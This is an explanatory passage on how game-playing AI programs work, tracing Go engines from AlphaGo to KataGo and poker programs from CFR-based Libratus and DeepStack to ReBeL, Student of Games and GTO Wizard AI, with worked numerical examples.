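Deep Blue combined deep search with a hand-written scoring formula, but neither worked in Go. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a typical Go position offers roughly 250 moves, so examining every sequence of six moves at Deep Blue's speed would take about two weeks, compared with about four seconds in chess.

Chess programs search fewer positions by using alpha-beta pruning, which skips any branch that cannot change the result. Pruning skips the most branches when a program looks at the best moves first, and the program still needs a reliable score for the positions where the search stops. Chess programmers could write rules of thumb for ordering moves and scoring positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the features that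 the chess program Stockfish scored besides the value of the pieces, including pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, each with a carefully tuned weight. Nobody found a list of features for Go that worked nearly as well.

Go programs before AlphaGo evaluated a position by playing it out to the end many times, with fast and largely random moves, and counting the wins. These rollouts require little knowledge beyond the rules, because a finished game is easy to score. Programs that used them reached strong amateur level, but random play is unreliable for judging a fight that only one exact sequence of moves can win.

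### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo and its successors rely on neural networks, which are formulas with millions of numbers that training sets from examples. A policy network gives each move in a position a probability, with higher probabilities for moves that look more promising. A value network estimates who will win from a position. In the later programs, one network produces both outputs.

Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to build a small, lopsided part of the game tree. It starts with the current position and repeats four steps:

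1. Selection: the program follows the moves that look most worth examining, according to the rule below, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it runs the network on the new position, which gives a probability for each move from there and an estimate of who will win.
4. Backup: it carries the estimate back along the path and updates the average value of every move on the way. What is good for Black is bad for White, so the estimate changes sides at each step.

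Each round is one visit. At every position along the path, the program selects the move with the highest score on

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of the program's estimates for this move so far, written here as a chance of winning between 0 and 1. P is the probability the policy network gave the move. The move has been visited n times, and all moves from this position have been visited N times in total. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) used a c of 1.1 for KataGo.

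Suppose N = 100 and c = 1.5. Move A has Q = 0.55, P = 0.4 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.65. Move B has Q = 0.50, P = 0.1 and 4 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.80. The program examines B, although A has the better average and four times the probability, because four visits give little evidence of B's value. If B's average stays at 0.50 and no other move interferes, B gets six visits in a row before A's score is higher again. If B proves better than it looked, its Q rises and it keeps getting visits.

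When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average value would be riskier, because that average may come from only a few visits.

Averaging differs from backward induction, which counts only the best reply. But the selection rule sends a growing share of the visits to the best replies, so with enough visits the average approaches the backward-induction value. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks better. A network sometimes makes large errors, and a search that always takes the maximum or minimum can pass the largest error to the top of the tree. In an average, errors in different positions tend to cancel. Their evidence comes from chess, where AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

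A good network can therefore replace a lot of search. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed after the 2026 match, thought Shin Jinseo had read out sequences better than KataGo but was less accurate at judging which resulting position was best.

### How search trains the network

Before training, the network's numbers are random, so it plays randomly. AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, improves these numbers in a loop. For Go, the network's input is a stack of 17 grids showing each side's stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. The earlier positions matter because of the ko rule.

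The program first plays a complete game against itself, with a search of 800 visits for every move. For each position it stores the share of the visits that each move received, π, and the final result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p and its value v for the position come closer to π and z. It does this by reducing

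(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first term is smallest when the value matches the result, and the second when the move probabilities match the visits. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search gave it 320 of the 800 visits. The target is now 40%, so in similar positions the network will propose that move more strongly. If the network's value was +0.2 and the player to move lost, the first term is 1.2² = 1.44, and training lowers the value. The updated network then plays the next games.

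A Go network can learn from search because search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a feedback loop in which training makes the network imitate its play with search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) measured how much search improves move choice on 22 hard endgame problems whose correct moves an exact solver had found. A strong KataGo network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with 100 visits. A much weaker network improved only from 40% to 44%, so a network has less to learn from search when the values the search relies on are poor.

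Search alone would only reuse the network's estimates. New information comes from the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. The network can first learn to judge positions near the end, because the result is only a few moves away. Searches from slightly earlier positions then reach positions the network already judges well, and accurate values spread back towards the opening. The process loosely resembles backward induction, but it covers only positions that come up in the games and searches, and it gives estimates instead of proofs. Eric Jang, who works on neural networks for robots, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it had always seemed mysterious how a network with ten layers could replace such a deep search.

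Self-play is much older than AlphaGo. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, cites the backgammon program TD-Gammon as a predecessor and says the main difficulty is keeping the process stable. The program can settle too early on a few moves, so in training games AlphaZero chooses moves in proportion to how often its search visited them, and it adds random noise to the policy probabilities at the start of each search. An update can also make the network worse. AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate games only after it had won 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network, and training still worked.

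### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind built four versions of this design, each with less human knowledge than the one before.

| Program | What DeepMind removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A hand-written formula for scoring positions | Expert games, hand-designed inputs, rollouts, symmetry, rules |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games, hand-designed inputs, rollouts | Symmetry, rules, a simulator that applies them |
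| AlphaZero | Symmetry, tuning for a particular game | Rules, a simulator, grid-shaped inputs |
| MuZero | The simulator inside the search | Grid-shaped inputs, legal moves in the current position, results of real games |

AlphaGo first learned a policy network from 30 million positions in human expert games. It then improved that network through self-play and learned a separate value network to predict the winners of self-play games. Its search combined the value network's estimates with rollouts. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

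AlphaGo Zero started from random play and did not learn from expert games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training the program beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Expert games are therefore unnecessary for superhuman Go. DeepMind also changed the network and the search, so the 100–0 score does not measure how much expert games had been holding AlphaGo back.

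AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position. Each position has eight such versions. The program trained on all eight, and during search it picked one at random for the network to evaluate, so that errors tied to a particular orientation would average out. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero, which played chess, shogi and Go, did not use it for any of them. AlphaZero also used nearly the same settings for all three games.

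AlphaZero trained on Go for 34 hours and 21 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. It then won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match shows that AlphaZero's more general method worked about as well, but AlphaZero may not have been the strongest Go program of its day, because DeepMind had trained its best version of AlphaGo Zero for far longer.

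AlphaZero still needed an exact simulator during search to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced this simulator with three learned functions. The first turns the recent board positions into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state. The third gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state. Training requires only that a hidden state lead to good predictions of moves and results several steps ahead, so it need not describe the stones on the board.

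MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, with a smaller network. It also kept up with AlphaZero when both programs had ten seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. This suggests that errors in its learned model did not pile up over long sequences, since deeper search should have exposed them.

MuZero learned Go with some information from the rules. Its training games took place on a real board, where the program received the legal moves in the current position and the winner at the end. It did not have the rules inside its search, so it could imagine illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. It learned to avoid imagining illegal moves because they never occurred in its training games.

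### KataGo

David Wu released KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 2019. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play and uses no human games, but Wu added some knowledge of Go. He told Go Magic that DeepMind had deliberately left out game-specific improvements to keep its demonstration clean, and that this left many easy gains for others.

Training ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, took about 74 years of graphics processor (GPU) time, spread over 2,000 GPUs. KataGo overtook it after about 1.4 years of GPU time, or 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs.

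Much of the improvement came from giving the network more to predict. A 200-move self-play game provides up to 200 examples for learning good moves but only one result, which does not show where on the board the loser made a mistake. KataGo therefore also predicts the final score and which player will own each point. Errors in the ownership predictions show which parts of the board the network misjudged, so training can correct them with fewer games.

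Predicting the score also helps KataGo when it is far behind. In that position, a program that chooses moves only by their chance of winning rates them all as almost certain losses. Wu wrote for Jane Street, the trading firm where he developed KataGo, that such a program begins to play extremely badly. KataGo also gives some weight to the score, so it can still tell good moves from bad ones. This makes it much better at playing games in which it gives its opponent handicap stones.

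Wu also added to KataGo's network a method called global pooling, which summarises the whole board at several stages and feeds the summary back to every point. AlphaZero's network consists of convolutional layers, in which the numbers at each point depend only on nearby points in the previous layer. Information needs many layers to cross the board, which is a drawback in ko fights.

A third change varies the amount of search from turn to turn. The policy learns best from long searches, but these slow down play, and the value needs many games to learn well. In its main run, KataGo searched thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns, eventually with 1,000 visits, and used 200 visits or fewer on the rest. It recorded only the thorough searches for training.

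Wu tested the changes by leaving out one at a time in runs of about two days. Training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength without ownership and score prediction, 1.60 times without global pooling, 1.55 times without Go-specific inputs such as liberties, and 1.37 times without the mixture of long and short searches. These factors and those for two smaller changes multiply to about 9, well short of the 50-fold saving over ELF. Wu suspected that short runs understate the benefits and that differences in hardware and programming explain some of the remaining gap.

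Most earlier reimplementations of AlphaZero could play on only one board size and under one set of rules. KataGo trained on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, with varying komi and different rules on ko and suicide. It receives the board size, komi and rules as inputs, so one network can handle all these versions. Version 1.3 added rules close to the Japanese ones, which are difficult to formalize for self-play.

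Training has since moved from Wu's processors to volunteers' computers, which play the self-play games and send in the results. KataGo's version 1.8 introduced the software for this. Enthusiasts also collect positions the program misjudges so later networks can train on them. In May 2026, the notes for version 1.16.5 still included a request for spare computing time and referred users to separate networks for 9-by-9 boards and for those larger than 19 by 19. The project has since reached version 1.18.1.

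The largest recent change is support for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. In a transformer, each point can draw directly on information from every other point, which addresses the same problem as global pooling. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) had already combined transformer and convolutional layers in an AlphaZero-type program and reported higher win rates in Go. In summer 2026, the Go analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that it had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network. It reported much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. AI Sensei sells this analysis and gave no test figures, so the announcement is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

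### Where the values go wrong

A KataGo estimate of 70% for Black is a prediction that Black would win about 70% of games if copies of the program played on from that position. It differs from the position's true value, because every Go position is a forced win for one side. The prediction is usually good in positions like those in the training games, but self-play between strong players reaches only a tiny and fairly uniform fraction of the possible positions.

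Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, lies well outside that part. It involves a long chain of stones that has a single liberty, but capturing the chain would leave the opponent worse off. Early choices also matter a hundred moves later. The ordinary KataGo of 2019 missed many key moves. Wu then trained it for another week on 28 processors, with about 70% of the games starting from positions in the problem. The retrained program found most of the surprising moves that human analysts had discovered over the years. It also suggested three new ones, which changed the likely result from a three-point win for Black to a win for White by one or two points.

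The design could therefore represent these shapes, but the network had lacked training on them. Adding examples works only for positions that someone has thought to include. Wu says that capturing races alone have too many combinations of liberties, eyes and kos for examples to cover them all. KataGo also makes errors with groups that form a closed loop, and opponents can exploit them. Even the 9-by-9 board, which was part of ordinary training, needed extra work. The main network's assessments of openings kept changing, so Wu trained a special network for several months, using games from many different starting positions.

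More search can correct some of these errors, but the search also depends on the network, whose policy can keep the program from trying a good move. In KataGo's 2019 settings, once the program has examined the likely moves, an untried move starts about 0.2 below the value of the position. If the policy gives that move a probability of one in a thousand, the program first tries it after about 33,000 visits to the position, when the exploration term has made up the difference.

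Wrong values are harder to repair. Husna and Müller had KataGo play against their exact solver in endgames that KataGo could win with perfect play. With 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of one set of games. On the harder problems, its success rate rose at first with more search, then began to fall. In one problem, it chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move when it searched longer. In another, where only one move wins, almost all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move.

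These mistakes show that averaging doesn't always cancel errors, because it works only when some are too high and others too low. If the network undervalues nearly every position that follows the winning move, the average stays too low however many visits are added. The problems are artificial, with many small areas of nearly equal worth and a margin of half a point, so the failure rate in ordinary games should be lower. The tests also used a convolutional network from before the change to transformers.

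### Why the method needs perfect information

A Go position has the same value whatever the opponent believes about the player. Only this property allows the network to learn from any game that reaches a position, and the search to examine one branch separately from the others.

Kuhn's three-card poker shows how AlphaZero's search fails when cards are hidden. Suppose the program holds a jack and is considering a bluff. If the simulated opponent can see both cards, as a Go opponent sees the whole board, it will call with a queen as well as with a king. The bluff then always loses two chips, while checking loses one, so the program never bluffs.

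Hiding the jack from the simulated opponent does not solve the problem. How often the opponent should call with a queen depends on how the program would play a king, which a search starting from the jack does not cover.

Giving the program the equilibrium calling rate doesn't help either, because bluffing and checking with the jack are then equally good, and nothing in the search leads the program to the right bluffing frequency. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address imperfect-information games such as poker.

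## Building a strong hold'em player

A hold'em program cannot work out its play for one hand in isolation, so most strong programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to adjust a complete strategy repeatedly. Early programs did all of this before a match. Later programs repeat part of it during every hand, and the newest combine it with self-play like AlphaZero's.

### Regret matching

CFR builds on regret matching, a simple rule for learning from past rounds. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses a point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a point. An action's regret is how many more points it would have earned than the action played, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret, so the player next chooses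 paper with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 2/3, and never rock.

Regrets add up from round to round. If the player now draws scissors and meets rock, rock would have been one point better and paper two. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next strategy is 1/6, 1/2, 1/3. In general, if R(a) is the total regret for action a, the rule is

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

where the sum runs over all actions b. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action equally often.

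A player's latest strategy may be poor at any point. For example, two players who both use regret matching can keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors. But the average of all the strategies they have used approaches equilibrium. This happens because regret matching pushes each player's average regret towards zero, whatever the opponent does. Average regret is how much more the player would have gained per round by using the best single strategy throughout.

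Suppose that neither player's average regret is above ε, and that Player I has won an average of w per round. Then no fixed strategy would have won Player I an average of more than w + ε per round against Player II's past strategies. A fixed strategy wins the same amount on average against those strategies in turn as it does against their average, so Player II loses at most an average of w + ε per round by playing their average strategy. By the same argument, Player I wins at least an average of w − ε per round by playing theirs. The value of the game lies between these two numbers, so each average strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε.

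The argument holds only for two-player zero-sum games, because it relies on Player II's gains being Player I's losses. After T rounds, the bound on ε is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

### From one decision to a whole hand

A hold'em strategy covers far too many decisions for a program to keep one regret for each complete strategy. CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps separate regrets at every information set instead. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give its formulas in compact form. The counterfactual value of an information set I for player i, when the players use the strategies σ, is

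vᵢ(σ, I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × uᵢ(σ, h)

The sum runs over the situations h that the player cannot tell apart, and uᵢ(σ, h) is the player's average result from h onwards. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to h. It leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had deliberately played to reach I. If it included them, a program that currently never bluffs would give no weight to anything that happens after a bluff, and could not learn how to play on from there.

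The regret for an action is the counterfactual value of always taking that action at I, minus the value of the current strategy. In each iteration, the program calculates these regrets throughout the tree, then applies regret matching separately at each information set. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), the weights ensure that keeping regret low at every information set also keeps it low for the whole game. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

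Kuhn's three-card game shows how this produces bluffs. Suppose both players start by choosing every action half the time, and Player I holds a jack. Betting loses 0.5 chips on average, because Player II folds half the time. Checking and then continuing at random loses 1.25. Player I holds a jack in two of the six equally likely deals, so the counterfactual values are a third of these results, or −1/6 for betting and −5/12 for checking. The current strategy is worth −7/24, which gives regrets of +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking.

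In the second iteration, Player I therefore bluffs with every jack. But Player II has also been learning, and now calls every bet with a queen or a king. Bluffing now always loses two chips while checking loses one, so the regret for checking rises by 1/3. The total regrets are now 1/8 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so Player I bluffs 3/8 of the time in the third iteration. The frequency keeps changing, but its average settles in Kuhn's equilibrium range of 0 to 1/3.

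A later version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after each iteration, so it returns more quickly to an action that did badly early on but has started to look good. In the example, checking would start the second iteration with a total of 0 instead of −1/8, and Player I would cut the bluffs to 3/11.

CFR+ made it possible to solve limit hold'em. Treating hands that differ only by suit as identical reduces the game to about 10¹³ decision points, few enough to store. Bowling and colleagues ran 1,579 iterations on 4,800 processor cores over 68 days to produce the program Cepheus. The best possible counter-strategy wins only about 0.1 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100) against it. The team called the game "essentially" solved because a person could play against Cepheus for a lifetime without being able to show statistically that it was beatable.

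### Making the no-limit game smaller

No computer can store a strategy for every decision point in standard no-limit hold'em. Researchers first dealt with this by solving a smaller game that resembled hold'em and using the solution to play the real one, a method called abstraction.

Some card abstraction does not weaken play. Before the flop, an ace and king of hearts play the same as an ace and king of spades, and merging such hands reduces 1,326 holdings to 169. On later rounds, programs also group similar hands into buckets and play every hand in a bucket the same way. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how much this weakens play in a version of hold'em that ends after the turn. Each betting sequence in this game has about 55 million information sets on the turn. With 200 buckets, the resulting strategy lost 68.5 big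 blinds per 100 hands to its best response, and with 20,000 buckets it still lost 34.6. For comparison, folding every hand in hold'em loses 75.

Bet abstraction limits the sizes a program considers, for example to half the pot and the full pot. An opponent can still bet $75 into a pot of $100. The usual response was action translation, which treats the bet as one of the sizes in the abstraction. By the formula for river bets, the program should call 57% of the time. If it treats the bet as pot-sized, it calls only 50% of the time, and the opponent earns an average of $12.50 from every bluff. If it treats the bet as half the pot, it calls 67% of the time, which is too often against strong hands. After a call, the program also uses the wrong pot size, which affects every later decision.

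Brown and Sandholm tested almost exactly this case in a game that ends after the flop. The opponent could bet three quarters of the pot, a size that the program's abstraction left out. With a leading form of action translation, the program lost 146.5 bb/100 to an opponent playing the best response to it, nearly twice what it would lose by folding every hand. The best method of calculating a new response to the actual bet reduced the loss to 11.9 bb/100.

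Adding more bet sizes to the abstraction helps, but every extra size multiplies the number of sequences that can follow. Waiting until the opponent bets and then solving only the rest of the game is more efficient. Every Go program does this, but in hold'em the obvious way of doing it can make the program worse.

### Why part of a hand cannot be solved alone

Brown and Sandholm explain the problem with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails, and only Player I sees it. Player I can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. Player I can instead play, and Player II then has to guess how the coin landed. Player I loses $1 if the guess is right and earns $1 if it is wrong.

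The price of selling matters to Player II's guess because it determines which coins Player I will want to play with, even though Player II acts only after Player I chooses to play.

| How often Player II guesses heads | Player I's result from playing heads | Player I's result from playing tails | Player I's average with the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | $0.75 |
| Half the time | $0 | $0 | $0.25 |
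| A quarter of the time | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Never | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | $0.25 |

Player II's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters. Player I then earns as much by playing as by selling, whichever side the coin lands on. If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails earns $0.50 and heads loses $0.50, Player II should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is the same.

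A hold'em player facing a river bet is in Player II's position. The opponent could have checked, and which hands the opponent bets depends on how much each hand would have earned by checking. The player needs to know those amounts to choose a calling frequency, even though the opponent can no longer check.

### Safe subgame solving

A program can get this information from a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after a certain point, and the program tries to play it better than the blueprint does.

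Suppose that in the Coin Toss blueprint, Player I plays three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Player II guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits the remaining quarter. Forfeiting is a deliberately bad extra option that pays Player I $1. Player I can average $0.50 against Player II's strategy.

The simplest way to improve Player II's strategy is to trust the blueprint's probabilities. In the blueprint, 60% of the coins Player I plays are heads, so Player II should always guess heads. But Player I can respond by selling every heads and playing every tails, for an average of $0.75. Researchers call this way of improving a strategy unsafe because it can leave the program easier to exploit than the blueprint was.

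Safe solving lets the opponent, Player I, leave at the start of the subgame, before Player II guesses. Leaving earns Player I what the best response to the blueprint would have earned, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Player II's new strategy must not make entering the subgame more attractive than leaving. If Player II never forfeits, this means guessing heads between half and three quarters of the time. Player I can then average no more than before, and only $0.25 if Player II guesses heads half the time.

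This still rules out the ideal strategy of guessing heads a quarter of the time. Brown and Sandholm's improvement, reach subgame solving, also considers what the opponent passed up to reach the subgame. Player I could have sold heads for $0.50, so Player II can let the value of playing heads rise from $0 to $0.50 without making it better than selling. This higher limit allows the ideal strategy.

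The difference was large in poker too. Brown and Sandholm used different numbers of buckets to solve the game that ends after the flop, then used each method to recalculate the strategy from the flop onwards. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in bb/100.

| Strategy from the flop onwards | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 28.4 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
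| Unsafe solving | 6.6 | 3.8 | 39.7 |
| Basic safe solving | 18.0 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| Reach solving with estimated values | 4.9 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Unsafe solving worked well when the blueprint was poor but very badly when it was good. A designer could not have predicted this without calculating a best response, which is impossible in full no-limit hold'em.

The method in the last row gives up part of the safety guarantee. It caps each of the opponent's hands at an estimate of what that hand would earn if both sides played well, instead of what it could earn against the blueprint. This works because an abstraction can estimate values well even when its strategy is poor. In one version of the flop game, the second player should win 3.7 bb/100. An abstraction 0.02% as large as the game gave an estimate of 3.5 bb/100, although its strategy for that player would lose 2.1 bb/100 to a best response.

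### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm, then at Carnegie Mellon University, used these methods in Libratus. They first calculated a blueprint strategy for an abstract version of the game. For this they used a form of CFR that samples parts of the game tree and skips actions with very negative regrets. Libratus mostly followed the blueprint on the first two betting rounds. From the turn on, it solved the rest of the hand without card buckets, and solved it again after every bet by the opponent, using the actual size of the bet. This is called nested subgame solving.

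A third part of the program ran overnight. It identified bet sizes that the human players had often used early in a hand and that were far from any size in the blueprint, then calculated responses and added them. The players had been looking for such gaps, and Libratus repaired them in its own strategy without building a model of how any of the players played.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professional heads-up specialists over 20 days. The players shared $200,000 according to their results, which gave them a reason to try hard. Libratus won by 14.7 bb/100, with 99.98% statistical significance. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts Libratus's total computation at more than 15 million core-hours, or about 1,700 years on a single processor core.

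### DeepStack and the value of a public belief state

Libratus could solve to the end of the hand because only one or two betting rounds were left. On the flop there are too many possible turn and river cards for that. A program looking ahead from the flop has to stop somewhere and estimate the values from there, as a Go program does. But a hold'em position has no value until the program has a probability for each hand each player might hold.

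*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the solution with an imaginary referee. Each player receives one of 52 cards, but only the referee can see them. On their turn, players announce how often they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the frequencies for the player's actual card. Everyone can then update the probabilities of both players' cards. This game has the same strategies and results as ordinary play, but no player has private information. Each position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player.

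Such a position is called a public belief state. It combines what both players can see with a range for each of them, and in a two-player zero-sum game it has a unique value. In Kuhn's game, the only public information after Player I checks is the check itself. If Player I always checks, the jack, queen and king are equally likely. If Player I bets every king and a third of the jacks, the range after a check is 40% jacks and 60% queens. These are different positions with different values. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a value network for such a game must receive both ranges as input. In hold'em, that means up to 1,326 probabilities for each player.

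DeepStack, which researchers at the University of Alberta and their colleagues described in *Science* in 2017, was the first program to use such a network for look-ahead in no-limit hold'em. At each decision, it builds a tree of the next few actions, runs CFR on it, and uses the network to estimate the value of every hand at the points where the tree stops. These values change with every iteration, because changing the strategy also changes the ranges that reach each point. DeepStack doesn't store a complete strategy, because safe solving at the next decision requires only its own range and the value of each hand the opponent might hold. Schmid and colleagues call this method continual re-solving.

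DeepStack's weakness was how it learned its values. Its designers generated random public belief states, solved them, and trained the network on the results. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning to judge Go positions by placing stones on the board at random, since most of the examples would never come up in a game. To compensate, the designers used their knowledge of poker to choose the random ranges, manually simplify the network's input, and apply abstraction near the end of the hand.

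### Adding self-play: ReBeL and Student of Games

ReBeL, the program Brown and colleagues built at Facebook, generates its training examples through self-play. It starts from the first public belief state of a hand, builds a limited tree, and runs CFR, using its current network to estimate values where the tree stops. The average values from this search become a training example for the starting position. ReBeL then moves to one of the positions at the edge of the tree and repeats the process until the hand ends. This is the same training loop as AlphaZero's, except that ReBeL uses CFR to search and its positions include ranges.

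In a version of hold'em where betting starts on the turn, ReBeL's network produced play about as close to equilibrium as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. ReBeL's advantage over DeepStack therefore comes largely from the positions it trains on.

Against a real opponent, unlike in self-play, ReBeL doesn't have access to the opponent's strategy, so it can't compute the right ranges. Instead, it picks one CFR iteration at random and assumes that both players followed the strategies from that iteration. A single action may look bad, but over many hands the actions have the right frequencies. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors program can choose rock with certainty in a particular round, as long as it does so in a third of all rounds.

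ReBeL beat Slumbot, the public program that had won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 4.5 bb/100, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It also beat Dong Kim, the most successful of the four players who had faced Libratus, by 16.5 bb/100 over 7,500 hands, though with a standard deviation of 6.9. It took at most five seconds per decision. Training used up to 128 machines with eight GPUs each to generate the hands. ReBeL still used some poker knowledge, including a list of at most nine actions to consider.

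Student of Games, from Schmid and colleagues, extends this combination to both kinds of game. ReBeL searches a tree of fixed depth, which suits poker because hands are short. Student of Games grows its tree during the search, as AlphaZero does. It alternates between running CFR on the current tree and adding positions that look worth examining. One network supplies both values and likely actions. The same algorithm, trained separately for each game, learned chess, Go, hold'em and the board game Scotland Yard. Schmid and colleagues proved that its play approaches equilibrium as the search gets longer and the network more accurate.

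This generality made Student of Games much weaker than AlphaZero at Go. It won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, although it ran 16,000 simulations per move to AlphaZero's 8,000. It was still much stronger than Pachi, an older program that relies on conventional tree search. With a lead of more than 1,100 rating points, it would be expected to win about 998 of 1,000 games against Pachi. Schmid and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of a top amateur, possibly a professional. They suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when no information is hidden. CFR also has to revisit the whole tree in each iteration, so the total time grows with the square of the number of iterations.

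In hold'em, Student of Games beat Slumbot by 0.7 ± 0.3 bb/100 over 3.1 million hands, a clear win but a much smaller one than ReBeL's. Student of Games considered only four or five actions at a time, which may explain part of the gap. So one algorithm can play both games well, but it did not match the best programs designed for each type of game.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles that began as an adaptation of ReBeL and ended up close to Student of Games. Both designs still have to list every private hand a player could have, which is easy with hold'em's 1,326 hands but impossible in games where much more is hidden. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), Kubicek and Lisý have a program learn its own abstraction for look-ahead, which improved the play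 of already trained programs even in large games.

### From supercomputers to GTO Wizard AI

The strongest public benchmark opponent is now a commercial product, GTO Wizard AI. Its maker, GTO Wizard, sells poker training to customers who want to study many kinds of situations, so the program has to handle any stack size and bet size. A stored strategy like Slumbot's would be impractical for this. GTO Wizard AI instead calculates its strategy during the hand, combining an equilibrium-finding algorithm with neural networks trained through self-play. It also plays tournaments and games with more than two players.

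In 2022 GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues compare this with the roughly 5 bb/100 that strong professionals win, but professionals play against other people, so the two figures measure different things. Slumbot's limited set of bet sizes also gives a program with flexible betting more mistakes to exploit. The margin shows that GTO Wizard AI is much better than Slumbot, but not how close it is to equilibrium. The company has not published the design in enough detail for others to rebuild it or to tell which part matters most.

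Libratus needed a supercomputer during play, but later academic work has made similar methods need much less computing power. Li and Huang divided each CFR iteration into seven stages and ran them in parallel on a desktop machine with five processor threads and one GPU. An iteration after the flop took about 50 milliseconds, even on a tree with more than a billion histories, so the program can complete roughly 100 iterations in five seconds. On a small river problem, it reached about a seventh of the exploitability of an established open-source solver in the same time. Li and Huang trained the program's value network with TurboReBeL, their faster version of ReBeL's learning method, for which they report a 250-fold speedup. They tested the solver's speed and how quickly it approaches equilibrium, but did not have the program play a match.

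### Does a strong player need CFR?

Every major program so far has used CFR, and for years many researchers thought that policy-gradient methods, a simpler alternative, could not work. These methods have a network play against itself, then raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. They are standard in single-agent problems. With hidden information, however, each player's best response keeps changing as the other learns, and basic versions can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers therefore based their deep learning methods on CFR or repeated best responses, and used policy gradients mostly as weak baselines.

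Rudolph and colleagues suspected that these baselines were weak because nobody had tuned them properly. Modern policy-gradient methods limit how far the strategy can move in one update and reward it for staying random. Both features slow the cycle in which players keep switching strategies to counter each other. In rock-paper-scissors, the limit stops a player from switching entirely to paper after meeting a lot of rock, and the reward pulls the strategy back towards a mixture. They thought that earlier tests had set the reward for randomness too low, because single-agent problems need less of it.

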